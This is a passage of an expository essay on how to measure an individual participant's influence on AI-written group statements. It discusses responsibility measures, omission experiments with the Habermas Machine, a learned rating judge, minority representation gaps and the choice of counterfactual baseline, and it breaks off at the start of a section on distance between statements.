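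Success also depends on which result a person wants. Suppose five people approve a consensus statement sentence by sentence, and a sentence stays only if all five accept it. If all combinations of votes are equally likely, someone who wants a sentence in succeeds one time in sixteen, while someone who wants it out always succeeds. Yet both are decisive one time in sixteen, when the other four accept the sentence. Measuring influence alone would therefore not show how strongly this procedure favors people who want a sentence left out.

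### Degrees of responsibility

Suppose a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0. No single voter was decisive, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but it seems odd to conclude that none of them had anything to do with the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for cases like this. Find the smallest number of other things, $k$, that would have to change before the outcome depended on this one person. The person's degree of responsibility is

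$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

In an 11–0 vote, five other voters have to switch, making the count 6–5, before one voter's switch would reverse the result. So $k = 5$, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, no other voter has to switch first, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The losing voters have a degree of 0. The survey *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility.

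Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total, so they are not shares. The eleven voters' degrees add up to 11/6, and the six voters' to 6. The Shapley value at 11–0 would be 1/11 each, because eleven identical voters divide a total of 1. Degrees of responsibility are therefore little use to someone who says that their view got too little weight compared with other people's. But they do distinguish a participant who joined a large majority from one whose contribution could not have mattered in any circumstances, even though both have the same leave-one-out effect.

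Definitions of causal responsibility can distinguish between people who made the same point. Chockler and Halpern use an example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown, so neither throw was necessary. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, because only her rock hit the bottle. Similarly, two participants may make the same argument while the model takes it from only one of them. But applying the definition requires equations for how the outcome came about, including whose rock hit the bottle, and nobody has such equations for how a language model turns opinions into a paragraph.

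The result also depends on which changes one allows. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the smaller voter is not a cause of the victory. If they may split their votes, the smaller voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, since that voter would become critical if the larger one split 4–4. For the resident at 5, if the only alternative is saying nothing, the degree of responsibility for the published figure is 0, because under any change to the other answers that keeps the mean at 5, the mean would still be 5 without this person. If the resident could instead have given a different answer, the degree is 1, since an answer of 10 would have made the mean 6.

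Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know beforehand. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A resident deciding whether to answer the council is in a similar position, because they don't know that the other four answers will average 5. They may reasonably expect to make a difference and then make none. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they had, which a moral judgment would need.

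### Impact without a hearing

All of these measures take the other participants' contributions as given. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought this misses much of what people want from politics. In a 1987 article, part of which he summarised in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990), he distinguished impact from influence. A person's impact is the difference they can make on their own, by voting for one decision rather than another. Their influence also includes the difference they make by leading others to believe or vote as they do. A leave-one-out effect, calculated with everyone else's text unchanged, is closer to impact in Dworkin's sense.

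So someone whose vote changed nothing may still have had a lot of influence in Dworkin's sense, if the majority hold their view because that person persuaded them. Suppose the resident at 5 had argued for a compromise at a public meeting beforehand, and two neighbours who had wanted 10 moved down to 8. The system received only the answers, and deleting the resident's answer would still leave the mean at 5.

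Dworkin's example of the opposite failure is censorship. If a government lets one citizen publish and silences another, both still have one vote and therefore the same impact, but nobody would call their political power equal. Similarly, a participant in the Habermas Machine whose argument never reaches any draft has an equal vote but no other effect on the statement.

### Whether representation is enough

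One could object that none of this matters if the statement matches what people think. The four residents with influence would presumably be glad to change places with the one who has none. Governments seem to reason this way too. *Success versus decisiveness* quotes A. Moberg on the negotiations at Nice in 2000 over voting in the European Union's Council of Ministers. He saw hardly any sign that member states sought decisive votes. He thought they wanted to protect their essential interests together with like-minded countries.

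Political scientists have argued over the same point for a decade. Martin Gilens wrote in 2005 that American policy was virtually unrelated to the wishes of low- and middle-income citizens. Peter Enns answered in 2015 that policy usually ends up where people in the middle want it anyway, which he called coincidental representation. Gilens rejected that as an answer in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) now argues that the original finding was misleading because researchers had looked only at issues on which income groups disagreed. He argues that this selection produced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in parts of the data differs from the pattern in the whole. The dispute has lasted partly because nobody can rerun a decade of American government without the middle class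 to see how policy would change. Researchers can at least rerun a system that writes collective statements with a participant's input removed.

The objection is hard to resist for a single statement about how to spend a surplus. Dworkin calls such decisions preference-sensitive, because the right answer depends partly on what people want. If the published figure is the one a resident wanted, it is difficult to say what the resident has lost.

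The objection is weaker when the right answer doesn't depend on how many people favour it. Dworkin's example is capital punishment, which does not become right because a majority approves of it. In such a discussion, a participant mainly contributes reasons, and a statement can include the participant's conclusion while leaving those reasons out. A measure of representation based only on conclusions would still give that statement a high score.

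Someone who is represented only by coincidence can also stop being represented when their views change. Suppose a council runs ten consultations, and the result matches one resident's views each time even though the system discards that resident's answers unread. In the eleventh, the resident's views change, but the result stays the same and no longer matches them. Measuring representation in the first ten consultations would not have revealed that the resident had no influence.

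That resident seems to have had a grievance from the start, and that is the best reason to think being heard has some value of its own. But people can be heard without making a difference, as in an 11–0 vote, where the result would have been the same without any one of them. Dworkin thinks people who are jealous of their influence treat political power as a private resource and not as a shared responsibility, so he would have little patience with participants who watch their share of influence. A participant can accept all of that and still want the system to read what they wrote.

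A single number can reveal little about how much one of the five residents influenced the result. Suppose one system averages all five answers and another ignores the third answer and averages the rest. Both publish 5, so they represent the third resident equally well, and both would still publish 5 if that resident's answer were deleted. But if the resident had answered 10, the first system would have published 6 and the second would still have published 5.

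## What participants' own ratings show

Anyone can calculate how far a published figure is from the number each resident wanted, but when residents answer with a paragraph, the simplest way to find out how well a statement fits their view is to ask them. Some researchers have secretly withheld contributions from the model and then looked at how the people who wrote them rated the statement. Others have asked thousands of people how well a summary reflects their view, without testing whose opinions changed it.

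### Omitting an opinion without telling its author

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), by Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, describes a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. Five people each wrote an opinion on a political or moral question, and a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla wrote statements meant to win the agreement of all five. For some statements, the researchers withheld one or two of the opinions from the model without telling anyone. All five people then rated their agreement with the statement on a seven-point scale and also rated its quality.

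People whose opinions the model had not received agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). Their quality ratings were only 0.10 points lower (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.25), so there may have been no difference in quality ratings.

The contrast helps rule out other explanations for the lower agreement ratings. The people left out might have been harsher raters, or the statements they read might have been clumsy, but either would have lowered their quality ratings by a similar amount. Bakker and colleagues tested the contrast directly, which is stronger evidence than finding one effect statistically significant and the other not. If leaving people out affected both ratings equally, a contrast at least this large would occur about four times in a thousand (t = 2.94, p = 0.0036).

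The contrast depends on people being able to judge the quality of the writing separately from whether they agree with it. The instructions told them to do this, and the researchers removed unreliable raters, but they acknowledge that quality ratings may partly reflect agreement. If so, some of the 0.10 probably reflects disagreement rather than writing quality, and the true contrast is larger.

It also matters that the exclusion was kept secret, because someone who knows that the machine never received their opinion may rate its statement lower out of annoyance. Everyone in this experiment believed they had been included, so the difference in ratings has to come from the text.

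### Why the average cannot settle one person's complaint

Let $R_i(s)$ be the rating that person $i$ would give to statement $s$. A participant who wants to know whether taking part did them any good is asking about

$$R_i\big(f(N)\big) - R_i\big(f(N\setminus\{i\})\big),$$

which is a leave-one-out effect with the participant's own rating as the value function. The experiment never measures both terms for one person. It compares people who were in with other people who were out, and as long as chance decides who is out, the difference between the two groups estimates an average.

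Very different individual effects can produce the same average. Everyone left out might have lost about half a point, or one person in six might have lost three points while the rest lost nothing, because somebody else in their group had made the same argument. A few people may even have preferred the statement written without them, like the objector whose letter got a street closure into the summary. An organiser can therefore cite the 0.47 as evidence that this system generally responded to what people wrote, but can't use it to answer a particular participant who says it did not respond to them.

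The figure may also slightly exaggerate what the average excluded person lost. Removing an opinion from one side tends to move the statement towards the people who remain, so they may rate it higher than they would have rated a statement written from all five opinions.

This early result comes from a 2022 model and groups of five. A current model might follow each opinion more closely or smooth over individual opinions more, and the experiment doesn't show which is more likely. The average effect seems likely to shrink in larger groups, since a statement for three hundred people has to reflect many more opinions than a statement for five.

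### Omitting everyone's critiques

Tessler and colleagues used omission to answer a narrower question about the Habermas Machine, which was whether participants preferred the revised statement because of what their critiques said. Participants had preferred it to the first statement about two thirds of the time, but they always saw it later, after writing a critique. They might have preferred it only because people tend to value things more when they have put effort into them, which psychologists call effort justification.

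To check, the researchers recruited another 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote a critique as usual, then rated and ranked statements from two versions of the machine, one that had received the critiques and one that had not. Since everyone had made the same effort, it could not favour either version. The groups still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, with a coefficient of 0.34 and a standard error of 0.12 after allowing for statement length.

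If the coefficient is in log-odds, the usual scale for models of this kind, it multiplies the odds of preferring the critique-based statement by about 1.4. A reader who would otherwise be equally likely to choose either statement would then choose the critique-based one 58 percent of the time, with an uncertainty range of about 53 to 64 percent. The effect is modest, but the whole range is above 50 percent.

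The measured effect is also that of the whole group's critiques together. Suppose the machine used four critiques in every group and discarded the fifth. The statements would still improve for most people and the coefficient would still be positive, but one person in five would have written a critique that had no effect. So the experiment supports the claim that the critique stage has an effect, but leaves open whether every participant's critique contributes to it.

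It has an advantage over the 2022 design in that each participant judged both versions. An organiser could combine the two designs by showing a participant pairs of unlabelled statements, one written with their contribution and one without, and asking which they prefer. In principle this would give a figure for a named person, but if their preference were as weak as the 58 percent above, they would have to read roughly 275 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it wasn't luck. A participant whose contribution made a large difference would need far fewer.

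### What a rating responds to besides the text

People can agree with a statement because it has changed their minds. In the Habermas Machine's main tests, participants reported after 30 percent of the discussions that their view had moved closer to the group's. After two thirds of the discussions, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their original opinion did. A high rating at that point shows that the statement matches what the person now thinks, but it is weaker evidence that the statement reflects the opinion they submitted.

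Trust in the system can also raise ratings. *Letter in Science (2025)*, by the research group MINT, summarizes a letter in which Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise the concern that participants may have judged the Habermas Machine's statements partly by how objective they took the machine to be. Cohen and Kugelberg think this trust may come from misunderstanding design choices such as the ranking method. Tessler and colleagues similarly write that people may endorse a statement that does not fully match their own view because they believe the process was fair.

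Some of their other results suggest that people's approval of a statement does not always reflect how fairly it covers the group's opinions. They asked 155 outsiders to compare the machine's statements with those of the human mediators. The outsiders rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings showed no statistically detectable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view. Participants' preference for the machine's statements is therefore poor evidence that the machine covered minority views better than the mediators did.

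People can also feel unheard when their ideas did reach the group. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment on groups with senior and junior members, some juniors felt ignored even when an AI system had voiced their ideas anonymously. A survey that asked only "Did you feel heard?" would record them as left out.

Zaghouani finds that critics of AI mediation commonly argue that endorsement alone is an insufficient measure of how good a deliberation was. That seems right for absolute ratings, but the two omission experiments are less exposed to the problem because they measure differences between ratings. Participants in each experiment had the same reasons to trust the system whether or not it had received their words, so trust should raise their ratings by about the same amount in both cases.

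### Asking thousands of people about summaries

Omission experiments need small groups and someone willing to run the system with parts of the input missing. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* instead uses a survey to study consultations with hundreds of responses. The first part of its dataset, DeliberationBank, comes from 3,000 people, who each gave an opinion on one of ten questions. Five questions asked people to take a side, for example on whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open-ended, such as how they would change the tipping system.

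Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, wrote 750 summaries from subsets of these opinions. The researchers then recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each person wrote an opinion on the question before reading the summary, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how balanced it was and how suitable it was for policymakers. They also compared it with a second summary on the same four points.

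None of these 4,500 people's opinions had gone into the summary they read, so their ratings measure representation and contain no information about influence.

### A model that predicts the ratings

The researchers trained a model called DeliberationJudge to predict these ratings. It is a version of DeBERTa, a small language model from 2020 that reads text and can be adapted to return numbers. DeliberationJudge takes the question, one person's opinion and one summary, and returns four scores between 0 and 1, one for each point. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 people's answers and kept the other 900 for testing.

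Its scale needs some unpacking. The researchers kept ratings on their original range from 1 to 5, but stretched the comparisons between two summaries to a range from −1 to 7, so that they could train on both together. They then converted everything with

$$y = \frac{\text{rating} + 1}{8}.$$

Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a difference of 0.08 between two scores equals 0.64 points on the original five-point scale.

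On the 900 people kept for testing, the judge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with the human answers across the four points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose chatbot in the comparison, reached about 0.20. On how well a summary reflected a person's perspective, the judge's ordinary (Pearson) correlation was 0.50. Its square is 0.25, so the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings. Using the score to predict one person's rating makes the typical error only about 14 percent smaller than guessing the average for everyone.

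Nobody knows how much better a perfect judge could do, because the dataset has only one rating for each combination of opinion and summary. Two people with the same opinion might well rate the same summary differently, and no judge could predict the difference.

The researchers also checked whether the judge ranked the five models that had written the summaries in the same order as people did. The two orders matched exactly for how informative the summaries were. For how well they reflected individual opinions, the rank correlation was 0.60, but two random orders of five models would agree at least that well about one time in six.

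The judge did worse on unfamiliar topics. The researchers repeated the procedure with two new questions, one on banning phones in schools and one on flexible working, with 100 opinions and 100 raters for each. The rank correlation for reflecting a person's perspective fell from 0.47 to 0.20. A much larger model, GPT-4.1, did no better when trained on the same data, scoring 0.16 on the new questions. A council that wanted to use this judge on a question about local parking would first have to collect human ratings on that question.

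### Comparing 18 models

Each question had eleven subsets of opinions, ranging from 10 opinions to all 300. Each of the 18 language models in the study wrote three summaries of each subset, and the judge scored each summary against every opinion in its subset, for a total of about 700,000 judgments. The judge takes about 0.03 seconds per judgment and could finish in six hours, while a chatbot taking eight seconds per judgment would need two months.

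The models scored fairly similarly. Averaged over the four points, GPT-5-Mini scored highest at 0.622 and the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, lowest at 0.550, a difference of just under 0.6 points on the five-point scale. All of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use to anyone choosing a model now. Scores also varied with the topic, and were higher for questions on which opinions were concentrated, such as tipping, than for the question about internet influencers, where opinions were scattered.

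The researchers looked at whether an opinion's position in a list of 500 or 1,000 affected how well the summary reflected it. They found no consistent trend from the beginning of the list to the end for either of the two models they tested. This finding is relevant to large consultations, where participants might complain that the model neglected their opinions because they came late in the list.

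### Two ways of being in a minority

The researchers used two definitions of a minority opinion for the two questions with 1,000 opinions each, one about tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives.

The first relied on people's own belief that they differed from most of the country. Those who were unsure counted with the rest.

The other definition used only the text. A program turned each opinion into an embedding of 384 numbers and looked for opinions with few close neighbours. On tariffs it searched separately among supporters, opponents and the undecided, so that an opinion counted as unusual only in comparison with others on the same side. On AI it first sorted the opinions into eight topics. Within each group it calculated a local outlier factor,

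$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{y} \frac{\text{density around } y}{\text{density around } x},$$

where $y$ runs over the 20 opinions nearest to $x$, and the density is higher when an opinion's own neighbours are closer. A value of 1 means that an opinion is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a higher value means that it is more isolated. On tariffs, the researchers took the top tenth of each group as the minority, which gave 108 people.

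| How the researchers picked the group | Question | Gap in the judge's score | Same gap on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who thought they differed from most | Tariffs | up to 0.08 | up to 0.64 |
| People who thought they differed from most | AI | about 0.02 | about 0.16 |
| Unusual text | Tariffs | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Unusual text | AI | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| At random | Both | 0.001 to 0.002 | about 0.01 |

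In each row, the gap is how much lower the summaries scored on reflecting the group's opinions than on reflecting everyone else's. The random groups were the same size as the groups with unusual text but had only a tiny gap, so size alone does not produce the difference. The researchers repeated the text-based test on all ten original questions and found an average gap of 0.036, against 0.001 for random groups. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so an organiser could not have avoided it by switching between these models.

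The two definitions mostly picked out different people. Among participants in at least one of the two minorities, only about 9 percent on tariffs and 10 percent on AI were in both. For two randomly chosen groups, each with a tenth of the participants, that share would be about 5 percent. One person who felt they were in a minority wrote that they were not sure about the tariffs and that more data was needed, which is close to what many others wrote. Another participant reported using AI to help ferment kombucha. The program flagged this answer as highly unusual, but the participant did not feel part of any minority.

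Anyone who tried to protect minorities by asking people whether they belong to one would miss the kombucha brewer. Relying only on unusual wording would instead miss the person who was unsure about the tariffs, even though the people who felt different had the larger gap on that question.

### Poorly represented, for unknown reasons

The gaps are based on the judge's predictions. Nobody asked the 1,000 people in either consultation whether the summary reflected what they had written. If the judge tends to give low scores to hesitant opinions whatever the summary contains, that tendency would account for part of the gap.

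If the predictions are right, the researchers suggest two explanations: people who felt different wrote with less confidence or clarity, which made their opinions easier to overlook, and the models passed over unusual opinions in favour of dominant patterns. Both are plausible, but the survey did not vary confidence or rarity alone. One could test the first explanation by rewriting a hesitant opinion in a confident tone, without changing its content, and generating the summary again.

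The gap for the unusual opinions could also come from how they were selected. The program chose them because they were unlike the others, and any short summary of 1,000 opinions will be closer to the common ones. A careful human summariser would probably leave out kombucha too. The study compares language models only with one another and has no human-written summaries on the same questions, so it can't show how much of the gap a better summariser could avoid.

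A low score is a reason to look more closely at how the system handled certain kinds of opinion. But the brewer can't tell from it whether the model discarded the mention of kombucha or counted it as one more example of using AI for a specific task. Only a summary generated from the other 999 opinions could help answer that question.

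## Choosing the statement to compare with

A summary of the other 999 opinions shows what the model would have written if the kombucha brewer had never taken part. But the brewer could also have submitted a blank form, written something noncommittal or described the opposite experience, and each would produce a different summary to compare with the published one. "Without my contribution" can mean any of these four cases. Researchers call the chosen alternative the baseline, and they use the word for both the substitute input and the statement it produces.

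### Six baselines for the same five answers

The residents who answered 2, 2, 5, 8 and 8 million, and whose council published the mean of 5, show how much the choice matters. Suppose the council keeps five answers in the calculation but puts a number $b$ in place of person $i$'s answer $x_i$. That person's effect on the published figure is then

$$\frac{x_i - b}{5}.$$

Counting a missing answer as zero gives effects of 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.6 million. Replacing each person's answer with a neutral 5 million gives −0.6, −0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0.6 million. The table adds four more baselines, including the figure the model would write if it received no answers, which the example assumes to be 6 million.

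| What replaces the answer | Effect of a person at 2 | Effect of the person at 5 | Effect of a person at 8 | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (mean of the other four) | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | 2 and 8 tie |
| Zero | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 | 8 |
| A neutral 5 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | 2 and 8 tie |
| Another participant's answer, averaged over all four | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 | 2 and 8 tie |
| The opposite answer (10 minus their own) | −1.2 | 0 | +1.2 | 2 and 8 tie |
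| The model's default of 6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.4 | 2 |

The rankings change from row to row, although the answers and the published figure stay the same. If silence counts as zero, the people at 8 are four times as influential as the people at 2. With a neutral baseline of 5, the two groups are equally influential, and with a default of 6, the people at 8 are half as influential as the people at 2. The resident at 5 ranks second with the zero baseline and last with all the others.

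The difference between two people's effects stays the same whichever fixed number replaces their answers. A person who answered 8 million always raises the mean by 1.2 million more than a person who answered 2 million. Papachristou and Kleinberg require this kind of stability when they compare two groups, so their measure must not change when any constant replaces the other group's opinions. The choice of fixed number only determines which answer counts as having zero influence, but that can change who seems to have the most influence.

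Someone who says nothing has not asked for zero, so zero is a poor substitute for a missing answer. It does make the five effects add up to exactly 5, like shares of the published figure. But *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that an input of zero always gets zero credit under this baseline. A resident who wanted libraries to get nothing would therefore appear to have no influence, even though their answer pulled the mean down.

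With a zero baseline, the influence scores also depend on how the question is worded. If the council had asked how much of the ten million to withhold from libraries, the same residents would have answered 8, 8, 5, 2 and 2. The zero baseline would then have made the opponents of library spending four times as influential as its supporters. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives a similar example, in which two equivalent models that code gender differently get different attributions from a zero baseline. Using the mean as the baseline avoids that problem, but the article warns that a truly neutral baseline may not exist.

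In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) used tables of data on fraud, credit and other risks, not opinions, to compare eight versions of the Shapley value. The versions differ in their baseline, which is what they put in place of missing information. Scores from the zero baseline did not agree with scores from versions that drew substitutes from real data. None of the eight made the 37 case reviewers more accurate, but seeing an explanation made them more confident. Influence figures published without their baseline could have the same effect on participants.

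### Finding a substitute for a paragraph

With written opinions, the simplest substitute is a blank, such as the participant's number followed by "no response". The model still receives five entries, but unlike deletion, the blank shows that somebody didn't respond. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can tell what is missing from a text, reports higher scores when a visible placeholder marks the gap. A model might also treat the blank as an opinion, for example by writing in the new statement that one resident in five is undecided, which nobody said.

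Even in groups of people, results can depend heavily on how one counts silent members. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 groups who had discussed a logic puzzle by text. About a fifth of the participants never posted a message. If silent members keep their last recorded answer, 24 percent of the groups ended in full agreement, compared with 57 percent if only those who posted count.

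Replacing a participant's opinion with a neutral text, such as "I can see arguments on both sides", keeps the number of opinions constant but adds a moderate one. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for private details in prompts. Deleting the details often makes the prompt less coherent, while replacing them can introduce false premises. Which does less harm depends on the task. In conversations meant to be personal, for example, replacing health details worked better than deleting them because the model kept its empathetic tone. A consultation remains readable with one opinion missing, so false premises are probably the bigger danger there.

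Substituting another participant's text keeps the group at five and uses something a real person wrote. On average, it changes the mean by the same amount as deletion. But replacing the resident at 5 with a person at 2 lowers the mean by 0.6, and replacing them with a person at 8 raises it by 0.6, so these shifts cancel out in the average. An organiser should therefore report the typical size of the shift as well as its average. If the substitute comes from the same consultation, its argument also appears twice in the input. Keeping a few opinions in reserve would avoid this.

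Comparing with the opposite view usually shows a large effect, because the input changes a lot. But it is often unclear what the opposite is. The opposite of "16-year-olds should vote in local elections only" could be that they should vote in all elections or in none. For the resident who answered 5, subtracting from 10 gives 5 again, so one would have to try 0 or 10 instead.

### What the model writes from no opinions

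An organiser can also give the model only the question. The resulting statement, $f(\emptyset)$, shows the model's default view, and its distance from the published statement measures the participants' combined influence. In the table, the five residents moved the figure from 6 to 5, and their individual effects of −0.8, −0.8, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to that change of −1.

Language models often have a default view. *IssueBench* (2025) gave models writing tasks without telling them to take a side. Each model had a clear default on at least 70 percent of the issues, meaning that at least half of its responses on each of those issues took the same stance. *MillStone* (2025) measured the views of nine models before giving them arguments for either side. The models leaned towards the "pro" position, and Llama 3.1 8B took it in 78.8 percent of its responses. The models nearly all agreed on about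 a quarter of the issues but differed sharply on others. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B favoured fighting in hockey, while Grok 3 mini strongly opposed it. Switching models could therefore change the baseline, and with it every participant's measured influence. Claude Opus 4 often refused to take a position, which would make those responses of little use as a baseline.

If the published statement matches the default, the model may have ignored the participants' views, or the participants may have agreed with the default. Giving the model a group with the opposite views helps to distinguish these explanations. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable test, in which language-model agents discussed bitcoin and veganism in groups that started with a large majority for or against. Groups that started against bitcoin tended to stay against it,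 but groups that started in favour could still turn against it. On veganism, the bias was towards approval. These agents were exchanging views rather than summarising other people's, but if a summariser had the same bias, its statement for a group that opposed bitcoin would look faithful whether or not it was based on their views.

### What else changes when a paragraph is missing

Deleting an opinion also makes the group smaller. "Three of the five participants" might become "three of the four", which changes the text even if the statement describes the same views. If two drafts in the Habermas Machine's election split the group 3–2, deleting a member of the majority leaves a 2–2 tie, which the tie-breaking rule decides. Comparing the two texts would count any resulting difference as the participant's influence.

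Deleting a paragraph also moves every later paragraph up one place. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) tested how much position matters with 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one in favour of abortion rights, one against and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six possible orders. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, by 0.02 to 0.04 on a similarity score, but whether an article came second or third made no detectable difference. Position had no reliable effect on measures of shared wording or factual consistency.

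*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no meaningful order effect in summaries of people's opinions, so order may matter only for some kinds of input. But a group of five is close in size to Ma's sets of three. Deleting the first participant moves the second into first place, and if order has a similar effect in a group of five, the new statement may lean towards that person just because they are now first.

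Small changes in formatting can greatly affect a model's answers. *What's the Difference?* (2025) put 500 opinion questions to a language model in versions that differed only in spacing or in the symbol separating the parts of the prompt. The model disagreed with about half of the opinions when the prompt used line breaks or extra spaces, but with 92 percent when it used a double bar as the separator. If deleting an opinion leaves a stray separator or an empty line, that could therefore change the collective statement, apart from any effect of removing the opinion itself. Deleting a long opinion also shortens the prompt more than deleting a short one, so people who write more could look more influential because of length alone.

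Generating each statement many times averages out random variation, but the side effects of removing a participant's opinion recur in every run. Researchers can reduce them by putting a substitute opinion of similar length in the same position, with the same formatting, or by shuffling the order of the opinions before each run, for both statements. Substitution also controls for group size, but it adds somebody else's view.

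### How much of the process to rerun

To remove a participant from the Habermas Machine, an experimenter must delete the person's paragraph and also decide what to do about their predicted ballot, rankings and critique.

The separate effects of removing a participant's opinion and removing their ballot need not add up to the effect of removing both. Suppose one participant is the only person to mention tax, and the draft that includes it wins by 3 votes to 2 with their vote. Deleting only their opinion from the drafting step removes tax from the statement. Deleting only their ballot leaves a tie, and if the other draft wins the tie-break, this also removes tax. The opinion and the ballot then each get full credit for the same sentence.

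*From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) warns that replacing parts of an input independently can produce implausible combinations. For example, a borrowed opinion in favour of cycle lanes might be paired with the original participant's critique that the draft includes too many. If an experimenter uses another person's material, the opinion, rankings and critique should all come from that person.

The experimenter also has to choose which step to rerun from. Deleting one critique and rerunning only the revision step shows what that critique added, given what the others wrote. This takes little computation, and every remaining critique comes from a real participant. But the others were critiquing a first statement that the person whose critique was deleted had helped to shape, so some of that person's influence remains in the input.

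*Habermolt* (2026) describes a working system with a similar complication. AI agents deliberate on behalf of users, who can edit or withdraw their opinions at any time, and any edit triggers a new aggregation. But each agent can read all the opinions and write its own candidate statements. If another agent has already used an opinion in a candidate that is still under consideration, withdrawing the opinion will not remove its influence.

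Rerunning the whole deliberation would require knowing how the others would have reacted to a different first statement. The original participants can't forget what they have read, and new participants would hold different opinions. Language models could simulate the participants, but Shao's experiment gives reason to distrust the result. Shao gave each language model agent a real participant's answer from before the discussion and had groups of these agents discuss the same puzzle. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone spoke, 51 percent reached full agreement. Simulations of these groups did so 85 percent of the time, or 96 percent when the model used its reasoning mode.

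When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, full agreement in reasoning mode fell only from 100 to 91 percent. A simulation like this would probably show that removing one person's messages made little difference, even if those messages had persuaded real people. There is no simple correction, because Shao also reports too little agreement among agents on a subjective task. For now, an organiser can measure a participant's effect on the software with some confidence, but not the effect they had by changing other people's minds.

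### Removing and replacing software agents

The clearest evidence that the baseline changes the answer comes from teams of AI agents, not from people's opinions. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much each agent contributed to its team's success at tasks such as programming and office work. They used four methods: removing the agent, asking a language model to guess what would happen without it, replacing the model behind it, and improving its instructions.

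Some teams had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to the others and writes the final answer. Removing it lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, measured as a Shapley value. Replacing its model, GPT-5.4, with GPT-OSS-120B changed the rate by between −4 and +3 points. The teams needed an orchestrator, but either model could fill the role. Few participants in a consultation have a role that everybody else depends on, so the difference between the effects of removing and replacing a participant is probably smaller there.

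Asking a model to guess the effect of a removal cost about \$7 instead of \$264 for one set of tasks, but the guess was wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed. More capable models did not consistently guess better. An organiser who asks a chatbot whether its summary would have differed without participant 3 can expect an equally unreliable answer.

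Lu and colleagues also used the scores to choose which agent should get better instructions, and the scores were more useful when they measured the effect of that same change. Choosing by the effect of better instructions led to an average success rate of 48.0 percent, compared with 44.2 percent when choosing by the effect of removal.

### Which baseline fits which complaint

If a participant complains that "my view was ignored", the comparison that best matches the complaint is with a statement generated without anything they supplied. But this can't show whether the system used the answer of the resident at 5, so the organiser should also replace that answer with a very different one. If the statement still doesn't change, the complaint is stronger, unless the participant was outvoted.

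None of the six baselines is suited to testing the complaint "my view got too little weight", because the effect each one measures depends on both a person's weight and how far their view is from the substitute. Everyone in the table has a weight of one fifth, yet the effects differ. Making the same change to each person's contribution avoids this problem. Raising any one person's answer by a million raises the mean by 0.2 million. With written opinions, an organiser could add the same request for benches to each participant's text in turn and see how often the request appears in the statement. If it appears when added to four participants' texts but never when added to the fifth's, the fifth participant has good evidence of unequal treatment.

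A rerun can't settle whether a participant's view was misstated, but it can help find the cause. The participant who wanted 16-year-olds to vote only in local elections could put that limit in their first sentence and have the system write the statement again. If the limit now appears, the model probably missed it before because of its position in the text.

The group may complain that the statement expresses the model's view and not theirs. To check this, it is best to compare the statement first with one the model writes without any opinions, and then with one it writes from the reverse of the group's views. If the original and reversed-view statements are both close to the one written without opinions, the participants had little influence on the result.

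## Measuring the distance between two statements

Whether two statements count as close depends on how one measures the distance between them, and some common measures treat a harmless rewording as a bigger change than an added "not". Suppose a system publishes this statement:

"The council should build cycle lanes on Mill Road. Disabled residents should keep their parking spaces."

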